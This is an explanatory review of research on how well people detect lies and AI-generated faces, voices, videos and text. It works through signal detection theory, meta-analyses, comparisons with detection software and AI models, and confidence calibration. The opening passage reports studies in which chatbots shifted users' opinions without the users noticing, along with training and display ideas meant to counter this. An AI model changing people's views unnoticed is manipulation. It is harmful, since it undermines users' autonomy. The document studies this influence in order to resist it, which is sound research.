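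It is unclear why the tutorial worked. Players rated their own knowledge of AI more highly afterwards, but neither this nor their trust in AI explained their lower odds of giving in. They also tended to rate the chatbots as more persuasive than the control group did, even though they gave in less. This fits the idea that people resist a persuader better when they respect the persuader's skill, but the researchers did not ask participants how vulnerable they thought they were. Chen and Chiu's training in Taiwan narrowed the gap between how vulnerable people thought they were and how vulnerable they thought others were, but the study did not test whether the training made them harder to influence.

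Sagarin and colleagues' results suggest that people need evidence about themselves, which AI products could easily supply. A chatbot could record a user's opinion at the start of a conversation and show it beside the new one at the end. This would give essay writers the kind of record that the investors had on their screens, though users would still have to decide whether the change was a good one. Wang and colleagues propose, but did not test, a similar display for shopping sites that would show customers which source had influenced them and which one they said had helped most.

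## How well people tell synthetic media from real

People who don't notice that a chatbot has changed their mind may still be good at spotting a fake photograph or voice. Researchers usually test this by showing people a mixture of real and synthetic items and asking which are which. Psychologists have long studied how well people detect lies in much the same way, and their results are a rough guide to what to expect.

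### Spotting lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people, with no training and no equipment such as a polygraph, judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 statements lasting a little under a minute. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fewer than one group in seven averaged more than 60%, and the best group averaged 73%.

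The judges recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what people told them. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people hesitate to call a statement a lie when doing so would label the speaker a liar. The judges' level of suspicion varied more between studies than their ability to tell lies from truths. In studies where judges caught more lies, they usually also mistook more truths for lies.

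When people judged whether a speaker was lying, those who could only see the speaker did little better than guessing (50.5%), while those who could hear the speaker did somewhat better (53% to 54%). A fake might be easier to spot than a lie because it can contain physical flaws, such as a misshapen ear or an unnatural pause, but it might also be harder because a forger can discard bad attempts.

### Sensitivity and response bias

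Signal detection theory measures sensitivity and response bias separately, using two figures:

H = share of the fakes that a person calls fake

F = share of the real items that a person calls fake

The theory assumes that every item gives the viewer some impression of fakeness, and that fakes give a stronger impression on average. The viewer answers "fake" whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions that fakes and real items give. Response bias (c) shows where the viewer has set the threshold:

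d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28. A person with a d′ of 0 can't tell fakes from real items at all. A positive c means the person leans towards answering "real", and a negative c means they lean towards "fake".

Suppose that Emil and Fay take a test in which half of the items are fake.

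| Person | Fakes caught (H) | Real items called fake (F) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emil | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Fay | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.76 | 0.90 |

Fay and Emil get the same score. Fay catches only half as many fakes, but she is better at telling fakes from real items. She loses points because she rarely answers "fake". If she lowered her threshold for answering "fake" to the neutral point, her accuracy would rise to about 65%, even if she got no better at telling the two apart. Emil's threshold is already neutral, so he can improve only by learning what fakes look like.

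Bond and DePaulo's participants had an average d′ of 0.24, which means they could barely tell lies from truths. Even with a neutral threshold, they would have been right only about 55% of the time, so their tendency to trust lowered their accuracy very little.

### What the pooled results show

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants in total. The table gives average accuracy and the range in which the true average plausibly lies.

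| Material | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

An earlier version of the review was titled *As good as chance* because every interval includes 50%. But intervals this wide don't establish that people were guessing. The interval for audio is compatible with accuracy anywhere from below 50% to about 80%. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, so the results describe how well people detected the output of generators that newer ones have since replaced.

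Diel and colleagues also calculated that people have a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake, and called this worse than chance. If 39% is the share of fakes that people caught, it mainly reflects how often they answered "real". With an overall accuracy of 55.5%, they would have recognised about 72% of the real items, which gives a small positive d′ of about 0.3.

*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still pictures of faces, with 13,197 participants. The average accuracy was 56.1%, close to Diel and colleagues' overall figure, but Stockner and colleagues could conclude that people do better than chance. Participants were again more accurate on real faces than on fake ones, and results varied widely between studies.

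A more recent and less optimistic review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), collected 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 and concluded that people don't reliably beat chance. Accuracy was clearly above 50% in all three voice results and three of seven image results, but in only two of 24 text results. The most extreme results came from small panels. Two poetry critics both picked out the AI-written poem, while 20 language instructors recognised only 28% of machine translations.

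Ramos's method makes it hard for a small study to count as better than chance. Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of participants and ignored how many items each of them judged, so a study with 20 participants needs an accuracy of about 72%, even if each of them judged a hundred items. Many of the text studies had 20 participants or fewer, so some that appear to show guessing may show modest skill.

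### Faces, voices and videos

In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, 1,276 people judged images, sound and video in a mock social media feed. They were right 51.2% of the time. They recognised 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of the synthetic ones. People who said they were highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.9%, and people who had never come across it scored 51.1%. Sound helped, as it does in detecting lies, with accuracy on 30 video clips at 50.7% without the soundtrack and 55.9% with it.

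People's accuracy at telling real faces from AI-generated ones ranges from about chance to 85% across studies. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, showed 2,203 American undergraduates 200 faces each, half of them real photographs and half generated by StyleGAN2, an older program. Accuracy was 49%, and the students took 69% of the fakes for real. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, revisit their earlier study, in which 1,667 adults were right 85% of the time. The AI-generated portraits in that study came from the versions of ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 available in July 2025.

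Both studies took their real photographs from the same collection, so the newer generators seem to have made fakes that were easier to spot. One likely reason is that StyleGAN2 was trained on that collection. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also discarded fakes with visible flaws, while Kim and colleagues' participants first practiced on four portraits and were told the right answers. A generator's age is therefore a poor guide to how well its pictures will fool people.

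People can tell AI-generated faces from real ones better than chance, even with limited visual information. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) showed 54 participants black-and-white faces with the hair and outline removed. Participants classified about 65% correctly, with no bias towards either answer.

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether recordings came from real speakers or from one of 138 speech generators. They compared the results with the same game from 2021, which had 472 players and 13 generators. Players caught about the same share of fakes (72.9% in 2021 and 71.2% in 2026), but the share of real recordings they recognised as real fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the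 flaws in synthetic speech but have become more sceptical of all recordings.

Greater scepticism can't be the whole explanation, because more sceptical players should also have caught more fakes. By the formulas above, d′ fell from 1.21 to 0.92 and the threshold moved slightly towards "fake", so players had become worse at telling synthetic voices from real ones as well as a little more suspicious. The 2026 game also drew on newer collections of real speech, some of which may have been harder to recognise as genuine. Studies of cloned voices mostly find accuracies between 60% and 80%, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), but sensitivity was about zero for the recorded scam calls in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026).

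Results for video are also mixed. In the second part of Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study, 1,901 students watched ten-second clips of people talking, half with manipulated faces, and were right 63% of the time. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people silent clips of films, historical scenes and nature, and accuracy was 60%. The researchers report a general bias towards assuming that clips were synthetic, but on average participants called about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones AI-generated, so they answered "AI" slightly less than half the time. Only real nature footage made them clearly suspicious, and they took about half of it for AI.

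The table applies the formulas to the average results of these studies. For Bond and DePaulo, "fakes" are lies.

| Material | Fakes caught | Real items called fake | d′ | c | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from StyleGAN2 | 31% | 33% | −0.06 | 0.47 | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues |
| Mixed media in a feed | 39% | 35% | 0.09 | 0.33 | *As Good as a Coin Toss* |
| Lies | 48% | 39% | 0.23 | 0.17 | Bond and DePaulo |
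| Videos of people talking | 50% | 25% | 0.67 | 0.34 | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues |
| Cropped faces | 65% | 35% | 0.76 | 0.00 | Sulimani and colleagues |
| Voices, 2026 | 71% | 36% | 0.92 | −0.10 | Müller and Choong |
| Voices, 2021 | 73% | 27% | 1.21 | 0.00 | Müller and Choong |
| Portraits from 2025 | 85% | 14% | 2.09 | 0.02 | Kim and colleagues |

People's sensitivity to fakes thus ranges from none to far greater than anyone's sensitivity to lies. The tendency to believe was strong for the StyleGAN2 faces and in the imitation feed, but absent or slightly reversed in four of the other tests.

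### Why the results differ so much

People's accuracy depends heavily on which generator made the media. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, built a set of 200 real photographs of the kind that people submit in small legal disputes, such as a dented car, a cracked screen or spoiled food. Six image generators then produced a counterpart to each. The 136 participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but only 48.5% and 51.0% for the two strongest generators, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max. In a study covered by Ramos's review, people recognised 64% of AI images overall but 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. In Müller and Choong's game, players detected 61% of the synthetic voices from commercial services and 77% of those from one family of mostly open systems.

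In a study by Sarfraz and colleagues, participants recognized 79% of the AI-generated clips that a program had animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description. Although 43% is below half, participants did very slightly better than guessing on the Veo clips, because they called only 36% of the real clips AI-generated (a d′ of about 0.2). The study used a different company's program for each technique, so we can't tell whether the technique or the program made the difference.

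Researchers also choose which fakes to show. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, ran each description through the image generator Midjourney several times and kept the most realistic portraits. Visitors to the website averaged 54% accuracy, but their accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%, so a different selection from the same set could have produced a much higher or lower average. Pavão argues that picking the best is realistic because people who post AI pictures do the same. Other researchers also select for difficulty. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) tested 58 videos on 100 people and used the results to choose the final 42. Müller and Choong's game showed players the more convincing generators more often, which lowers average accuracy compared with showing every generator equally often.

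The share of fakes in a test matters as well, because accuracy depends on it:

accuracy = share of fakes × H + share of real items × (1 − F)

Emil would score 60% whatever the share of fakes. Fay, who rarely answers "fake", would score 84% if one item in ten were fake and 42% if eight in ten were. Most laboratories use an even mixture, as did 343 of the 384 groups in Bond and DePaulo's review. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), which reanalyses that review, calls the even split "ubiquitous". An exception is *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), in which reviewers judged videos of disasters and other crises. The pool held about nine generated videos for every real one, but reviewers were more accurate on the real videos (71.9% of judgments correct) than on the generated ones (60.3%). They could also answer "uncertain",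 which counted as wrong.

Every test also puts people on their guard by asking whether an item is real. In one study in Ramos's review, participants chatted by text with either an AI or a human. They identified their partner correctly 85% of the time when researchers had told them beforehand that it might be an AI, and 52% of the time without that warning. Suspicion alone would have made them better at identifying AI partners but worse at identifying human ones, so the warning probably also made them better at telling the two apart, perhaps because they could ask awkward questions. Only 21 people took part, all women, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

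A warning can't help as much with a photograph as with someone people can question, but it may make them look for longer. In Pavão's experiment, participants took an average of 7.3 seconds per image. Quick answers were barely better than chance, and accuracy improved the longer people looked. This may be because careful people take longer, but the result suggests that people scrolling past pictures in a feed will do worse than the participants did.

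### People against software

Several of these studies also tested detection software on the same items. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) made the broadest comparison for video, with 200 people and 95 detectors. The researchers became interested after an American judge asked for a deepfake of a wood-chopping video. Detectors failed to recognise the deepfake, so the researchers asked volunteers to film themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet, then swapped the faces with free tools.

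| Material | People's accuracy | Software's accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from StyleGAN2 | 49% | 97% | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues |
| Videos of people talking | 63% | 49% | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues |
| Videos from YouTube | 74% | 61% (average of 95 detectors) | Postiglione and colleagues |
| Home videos | 78% | 54% (average of 95 detectors) | Postiglione and colleagues |
| Voices, 2026 | 69% | 94.5% | Müller and Choong |
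| Portraits from 2025 | 85% | 58% to 93% (19 models) | Kim and colleagues |

Specialised detectors do well on material like their training examples but can fail on anything else. The program that recognised 97% of StyleGAN2's faces looks for traces that such generators leave. The program that scored 49% on videos had been trained on a different set, and it labelled 86% of the real videos fake. Postiglione and colleagues' detectors also tended to flag real home videos, whereas people tended to miss the well-made fakes.

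General-purpose AI models have made different mistakes. In Tan and colleagues' study, four of them, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, never labeled a real photograph as fake, but they detected an average of only 5.9% of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the most convincing generator.

In June and July 2026, Kim and colleagues made the fairest comparison between AI models and people. They showed 19 models the portraits from their earlier experiment, one at a time and after the same four practice examples. The best models from June only matched adults in their twenties and thirties, but models released in July did better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties.

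Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was good at telling AI portraits from real photographs but biased toward calling them fake. It caught all 132 AI portraits and had the highest sensitivity (d′) of any model, 3.4 compared with about 2.4 for young adults. But it also called 23% of the real photographs fake, so its accuracy was 88.6%, no better than that of a person in their twenties. Other models were much more biased. Claude Opus 4.8 called about two-thirds of the real photographs fake, while Llama 4 Maverick accepted nearly everything as real. People of every age showed little bias in either direction.

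The models' lead may not extend to other fakes. The portraits came from year-old generators, and these July models were not tested on the legal photographs that earlier models had failed on. About a quarter of the models' answers also changed at least once when Kim and colleagues changed the practice examples, though some of this was ordinary variation between runs.

### Training, talent and age

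Training seems to help, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. In experiments that tried to improve detection, average accuracy was 65.1% in Diel and colleagues' review and 62.2% in Stockner and colleagues'. Diel and colleagues also counted methods, such as giving people advice from an AI or exaggerating a deepfake's flaws, that make the task easier without teaching people anything they could use on their own.

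Fay could gain 5 points just by becoming more suspicious, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that people have become better at telling fake from real. The gain in Diel and colleagues' review is probably too large to come from suspicion alone. More suspicion could raise accuracy from 55.5% to 65.1% by itself only if untrained people caught about 14% of fakes and called 3% of real items fake, and no group in the table of d′ values was nearly that trusting. But the trained and untrained results come from different sets of experiments, so some of the gain may reflect easier material.

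Experiments differ on whether feedback helps people detect synthetic media. Müller and Choong's game showed players the right answer after each recording. Players scored 67% in their first five rounds, and those who played more than 15 rounds scored 71%, with no improvement after about 20. Some of this gain may come from weaker players giving up, since only 136 of the 1,768 players were left by round 50. Sulimani and colleagues describe a study of synthetic faces in which feedback after every answer made no difference. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted about 73% of fake voices, and hearing examples first helped only slightly. In *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed attempts to improve detection and also found mixed results.

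Some people have a talent for telling AI-generated faces from real ones. Dunn, White and colleagues, in *Too good to be true*, tested 36 super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising human faces. They outperformed a typical sample by 15% but a group of motivated volunteers by only 7%, so effort may account for part of the advantage. AI faces tend to be unusually average, with few of the oddities that real faces have. The super-recognisers were more likely to call a face AI-generated the more average it was, but the volunteers were not. This shows that the super-recognisers were responding to a real difference between the faces and were not just more suspicious in general.

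Older people were less accurate in some tests. Kim and colleagues' participants scored about 88% in their twenties and 66% in their sixties. Neither older nor younger participants leaned towards answering "real" or "fake", but the older ones were less able to tell the two apart. Accuracy also fell with age in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, especially when the items included sound. Müller and Choong found no such trend among their players, but they analysed only those aged 18 to 49.

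### Judging together

Pooling several people's judgments can help more than training. Postiglione and colleagues gave each person 60 of their 1,000 videos, so about six people judged each one. They averaged the ratings, giving more weight to people who had done well on other videos. Accuracy rose from 74% to 89% for the videos from YouTube and from 78% to 93% for the home videos. Adding the detectors' ratings raised accuracy to 94% for the YouTube videos but did not improve it for the home videos.

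A rough calculation shows why pooling works so well. If six people are each right 78% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, a majority vote, with ties settled by a coin toss, will be right about 93% of the time, the same as the pooled ratings. But pooling lowers accuracy when an item fools most people. If 26% of individuals recognise a picture correctly, as with the hardest image in Pavão's experiment, a vote among six will be right about 11% of the time.

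Online communities pool judgments too, but their members can read each other's comments before answering. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied a year of posts on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people discuss whether pictures and videos are real. A bot summarises the comments as a single verdict. In 285 posts where the poster had supplied the answer, the verdict was right 72.3% of the time. The community caught 80% of the AI items but also called 33% of the real ones AI, which gives a d′ of about 1.3 and a bias towards "fake". People chose these posts to test the community, so they were probably harder to judge than what most users see.

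During the year, the forum's odds of mistaking a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month. Its odds of catching AI items rose by 14% a month, although that trend could be due to chance, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. Growing suspicion without growing skill would produce this pattern. In Müller and Choong's game, by contrast, players rejected more real recordings without catching more fakes.

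The forum's discussions may still have helped in a way that averaging cannot, because one person who finds the original photograph can settle for everyone whether a picture is real, however convincing it looks. About 70% of the reasons users gave concerned how an item looked or sounded, and only 4% involved tracing its source. The bot's summaries of the discussions mentioned an item's origin about four times as often as individual comments did.

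## How confidence relates to accuracy

A person who can't tell whether a video is fake can still avoid being fooled if they know they are guessing, because they can look for its source or ask someone else. People who are wrong and certain see no reason to check. Many researchers report that people are overconfident about spotting fakes, but they use "overconfident" for several different claims, and the evidence supports some of these much better than others. Ahmed's participants, for instance, thought they were better than other people at spotting deepfakes, which is a claim about rank, not about how often they were right.

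### What overconfidence can mean

Suppose Gita, Hugo and Ida each judge 20 faces, half of them fake. After each face they state the chance that their answer is right, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). Gita says 75% every time and gets 11 right. Hugo says 90% for ten faces and gets nine right, then says 50% for the other ten and gets five right. Ida says 50% every time and gets ten right.

Calibration concerns whether confidence matches accuracy, and resolution concerns whether a person is surer when they are right:

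overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are right

resolution = average confidence when right − average confidence when wrong

| Person | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) | Resolution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 75% | 55% | 20 | 0 |
| Hugo | 70% | 70% | 0 | 19 |
| Ida | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Gita is overconfident, and her ratings don't help anyone tell which of her answers to trust. When Hugo says 90%, he is right 90% of the time, so a friend could act on his confident answers and ignore the rest. Ida is as well calibrated as Hugo, but only because she never gives a confident answer.

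A person's average confidence can match their accuracy even when they are poorly calibrated. If Hugo had said 50% for the ten faces he mostly got right and 90% for the ten he was guessing at, his average confidence would still have been 70%. But his resolution would have been −19 points, because he would have been more confident when he was guessing.

Whether confident people are more accurate than others is a separate question. Gita is more confident than Hugo on average but less accurate, so anyone who picked the more confident one as an adviser would get the less accurate one, even though Hugo's confidence is an excellent guide to which of his own answers are right. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) drew this distinction for eyewitnesses. Jurors who hear one witness describe a crime will probably rely most on the statements the witness makes confidently. That is wise if the witness's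 confident statements are more accurate than their hesitant ones, even if confident witnesses are no more accurate than hesitant ones.

### Lies as a precedent

Researchers studied how confidence relates to accuracy in detecting lies long before they studied it for deepfakes. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, pooled 18 independent samples and found an average correlation of .04 between judges' confidence and their accuracy, which could easily be zero. More confident judges were, however, more likely to think a message truthful, whether or not it was.

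People's confidence can hardly predict their accuracy well when they can barely tell lies from truths. In signal detection theory, people feel confident when an item strikes them strongly as real or fake. If impressions of real and fake items overlap almost completely, a strong impression is only slightly more likely to be right than a weak one.

Researchers often measure this kind of insight with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means no insight and 1 means perfect insight. The theory implies that a person's ability to detect fakes or lies limits how high their AUROC can be. By a rough calculation, an unbiased person with a d′ of 0.24, the average in Bond and DePaulo's review of lie detection, would reach only about 0.54 even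 if they used their impressions perfectly. The ceiling rises to about 0.64 at a d′ of 0.85 and about 0.81 at a d′ of 2.1, which is roughly the d′ Kim and colleagues' participants achieved with portraits. Poor insight is therefore partly a consequence of poor detection and not always a separate failing.

### The first deepfake studies

Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021), in *Fooled twice*, told 210 people that each of 16 ten-second videos had a 50% chance of being a deepfake, then had them watch the videos. After each one, participants rated the chance that they had judged it correctly, from 50 to 100. They were right 57.6% of the time, but their average confidence was about 78%, so they were overconfident by about 20 points.

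Köbis and colleagues also tested whether people would do better if they tried harder. They gave 64 participants a text on the harm that deepfakes can do, and offered 72 others £3 if one of their answers, chosen at random, was right. The remaining 74 got neither. The three groups averaged 9.3, 9.2 and 9.1 correct answers, so the researchers concluded that people fail to spot deepfakes because of inability, not lack of effort. The test was limited because more than three-quarters of participants already rated their motivation at 6 or 7 out of 7.

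At the end, participants estimated how many of the 16 videos they had judged correctly, and earned 50 pence if they came within one of the true number. They overestimated again, with no reliable difference among the three groups. But the published test result implies that they overestimated by only about half to three-quarters of a video on average, or 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 20 points on the earlier measure for the same videos.

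In an earlier experiment that Köbis and colleagues describe, people also overestimated their ability to tell AI-generated text from human writing, but not when they could earn money for an accurate estimate. In the video experiment, people still slightly overestimated their ability when they could earn 50 pence for an accurate estimate. Because everyone could earn the 50 pence, the experiment doesn't show whether the payment lowered their estimates.

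### When the people who were fooled most were the surest

In *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023), participants who made more errors on AI-generated faces tended to be more confident (a correlation of .385), although the researchers had predicted the opposite. The study showed 124 white Americans 100 white faces each, half real and half generated by StyleGAN2. Participants judged whether each face was human or AI, then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They judged 65.9% of the AI faces to be human, but only 51.1% of the real ones.

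For real faces, however, the correlation was −.235, so more confident people made fewer errors. Response bias could explain both results. If people who tend to answer "human" also feel more confident, confidence will go with errors on AI faces and correct answers on real ones. DePaulo and colleagues found a similar link among people judging lies. The correlation of .385 for AI faces is therefore weak evidence that the least skilled people were the most confident, because it may reflect a tendency to answer "human" as much as a lack of skill.

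Miller and colleagues also calculated meta-d′, which measures insight in the same units as d′. Meta-d′ was negative for 59% of participants, meaning they were more confident when wrong than when right. Participants with low d′ also tended to have low meta-d′ (a correlation of .479). The researchers interpreted this to mean that the poorest performers were the least aware of their errors.

These participants may have used their impressions normally and still been misled by them. Meta-d′ equals d′ when a person makes full use of the impressions behind their answers. The average d′ here was −0.49, so participants responded to a difference between the two kinds of face but interpreted it backwards. People who do this will be most confident when the misleading impression is strongest. The result shows that these faces could make people confidently wrong, but it doesn't establish that the people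 fooled most often were also unusually bad at noticing their own mistakes.

### Single answers and total scores

In *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*, Somoray and Miller (2023) repeated much of Köbis and colleagues' procedure with 454 unpaid volunteers, recruited mostly through Reddit and Facebook. The volunteers judged 20 videos, knowing that exactly half were deepfakes. Some first read ten tips, such as checking whether the skin looked too smooth. The tips raised neither accuracy nor confidence.

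| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Videos judged correctly | 61% |
| Average confidence after each video | 74% |
| Share they later thought they had judged correctly | 51% |

The volunteers overestimated their accuracy by 13 points when asked after each video, but underestimated it by 10 points when asked about the whole test. Somoray and Miller suggest that people rely on a feeling of certainty when judging a single video. When asked about all 20 videos, they may instead remember that guessing would get about ten right.

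People may also leave lucky guesses out when they estimate their scores. An average estimate of 51%, with a standard deviation of 19 points, implies that about half of the volunteers thought they had done no better than chance, and that many thought they had done worse. Someone who felt sure about six of the 20 videos and guessed on the other 14 might estimate a score of six, although about seven of the guesses would have been right too.

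The question format may also matter. People rated their confidence about single videos on a scale from 50 to 100, so someone who marked the middle because they weren't sure how to use the scale would record 75% confidence. That is close to the averages of 74% in this study and 78% in Köbis and colleagues' study. For the question about the total, people typed a number into an open box. Somoray and Miller recommend using the same format for both questions, which would show how much of the gap comes from the scale.

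The evidence is mixed on whether people overestimate their overall performance on a detection test. One experiment found a small overestimate and the other found a larger underestimate, but both found clear overconfidence about individual videos.

### The Dunning–Kruger pattern

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge to notice this, so the worst performers overrate themselves most. Köbis and colleagues reported the same pattern for deepfakes. The fewer videos people judged correctly, the more they overestimated their score (correlation of −.475).

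Much of this pattern can arise even if everyone is equally good at judging their own ability. Suppose 100 people judge 20 faces by tossing a coin, and each expects to get 12 right. By luck, the lowest-scoring quarter will average about 7 and the highest-scoring quarter about 13. The lowest quarter will seem to overrate themselves by about five faces and the highest quarter to underrate themselves by about one, although all 100 have the same skill and made the same guess about it. If they took the test again, both quarters would average about 10.

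The cause is regression to the mean. Replication Index, a blog on psychological research, reports the critics' argument that as long as people don't know their own performance perfectly, low performers are bound to overestimate it and high performers to underestimate it. A correlation between scores and overestimates exaggerates the pattern further, because the score appears on both sides:

overestimate = estimated score − actual score

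An unusually low score automatically makes the overestimate larger. Similarly, Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation is partly mechanical because people who do badly have more room to be overconfident.

Somoray and Miller found no Dunning–Kruger pattern. Their more accurate volunteers gave slightly higher estimates of their total score (a correlation of .18). But this result may not conflict with that of Köbis and colleagues, who instead correlated scores with overestimates and found −.475. Somoray and Miller's correlation and the spreads they report (13 points for actual scores and 19 for estimates) imply a correlation of about −.46 between scores and overestimates. The two teams seem to have seen almost the same relationship and analysed it differently.

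Psychologists still disagree about the Dunning-Kruger effect. According to McGill University, Patrick McKnight, a psychologist who had been teaching the effect to students, became convinced that it was an artefact of measurement after he reproduced calculations by another critic, Edward Nuhfer. In 2020, Gignac and Zajenkowski found that people misjudged their own intelligence by about the same amount at every level of measured intelligence. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected to how they had converted people's self-ratings. According to a reply, *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect*, the conversion that Hiller recommended also produced no evidence for the effect.

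A defence of the effect in The Psychologist, a British magazine, cites research on medical residents, chess players and other groups. It also cites a 2021 study in which the people who were worst at telling false news from real showed little awareness of their poor performance and were the most willing to share false stories. The article describes critics' complaint that researchers "double-dip" by using one test score both to sort people into good and bad performers and to judge how accurate their self-ratings are.

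Deepfake researchers could avoid this problem by sorting people by their scores on half of the videos, then comparing their estimates with their scores on the other half. Bad luck on the first half would then not lower people's scores on the second. Until somebody does this, the evidence that the people worst at spotting deepfakes are the most overconfident is weak.

### Whether confident people are better detectors

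The largest data set on this question comes from Kim and colleagues' earlier study of 1,667 adults. After judging 20 portraits, and before seeing their scores, participants rated their confidence in detecting AI images from 1 to 5. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) first analysed phone and computer users' answers separately, and Kim and colleagues later reanalysed them together.

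The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that the more confident of two randomly chosen people also scored higher. These conversions are rough and ignore ties.

| Material and measure of confidence | Correlation with accuracy | More confident person scored higher | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | .04 | 51% | DePaulo and colleagues |
| Deepfake videos, estimated total | .18 | 56% | Somoray and Miller |
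| Deepfake videos, average per video | .22 | 57% | Somoray and Miller |
| AI portraits, on a computer | .27 | 59% | Kim and Kim |
| AI portraits, on a phone | .41 | 64% | Kim and Kim |
| AI portraits, all participants | .38 | 63% | Kim and colleagues |

More confident people were better on average at detecting AI portraits, but the correlation was too weak for one person's confidence to be a reliable sign of their accuracy. Part of the correlation reflects age, since older participants were both less accurate and less confident. Among phone users, confidence still predicted accuracy after Kim and Kim controlled for age, sex and experience with AI images, so people knew something about their own ability beyond what their age would suggest. Participants found the study online and chose to take part, so the general public may include a larger share of people who misjudge their own ability.

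These correlations don't show whether the participants were overconfident. A confidence rating of 4 out of 5 can't be compared directly with a share of right answers, and the correlation would have been the same if every participant had rated their confidence one point higher.

Kim and colleagues measured calibration and resolution for 19 AI models, which gave a confidence rating for every portrait. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and it was 8.5 points more confident when right than when wrong. Llama 4 Maverick was overconfident by 29 points. The human participants rated their confidence only once, so there are no comparable figures for them. When Kim and colleagues write that models have not overtaken people's calibration, they mean that people balance "real" and "AI" answers more evenly.

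### Confidence that carries over when skill does not

In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), 172 people aged 18 to 30 each judged 40 faces and 40 voices and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each answer.

| Measure | Faces | Voices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.5% | 54.0% |
| Average confidence | 3.74 | 3.79 |
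| Confidence when right | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Confidence when wrong | 3.51 | 3.74 |
| AUROC | .59 | .48 |

The participants were much worse with voices than with faces but no less confident. People who were more confident about faces tended to be more confident about voices too, and confidence in one task accounted for 66% of the variation in confidence in the other. Skill (d′) in one task accounted for only 2% of the variation in skill in the other, and even that small relationship could be due to chance (p = .053).

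Confidence may be mostly a personal habit and a poor guide to skill. The evidence for the habit is strong, but the evidence that the two skills are unrelated is weaker, because each d′ came from only 40 answers and voice scores were so close to chance that much of the difference between people was luck. By a rough calculation, people's two scores would have correlated at only about .35 even if both tests measured exactly the same skill. The observed correlation was about .15, which is consistent with a moderate shared skill. Average confidence over 40 ratings is a very steady measure, so a shared habit is easy to detect.

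Participants had insight into their accuracy on faces. Their AUROC of .59 was not far below the maximum of about .64 for people with their d′. For voices, the two measures of insight disagree, because people were slightly more confident when they were right but had an AUROC slightly below .5. Their confidence about voices was probably almost unrelated to their accuracy, and with an average d′ of 0.20, the relationship could not have been strong.

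Small differences in skill between people affect most research on confidence and deepfakes. On a 16-video test like the one by Köbis and colleagues, luck alone would give people's scores a standard deviation of roughly 11 to 12 percentage points. The actual figure was 11.6, so there were almost no differences in skill for confidence to reflect. Skill varied more in the portrait study, where older people scored far lower than younger ones. This may explain much of the gap between the correlations of .04 for lies and .38 for portraits.

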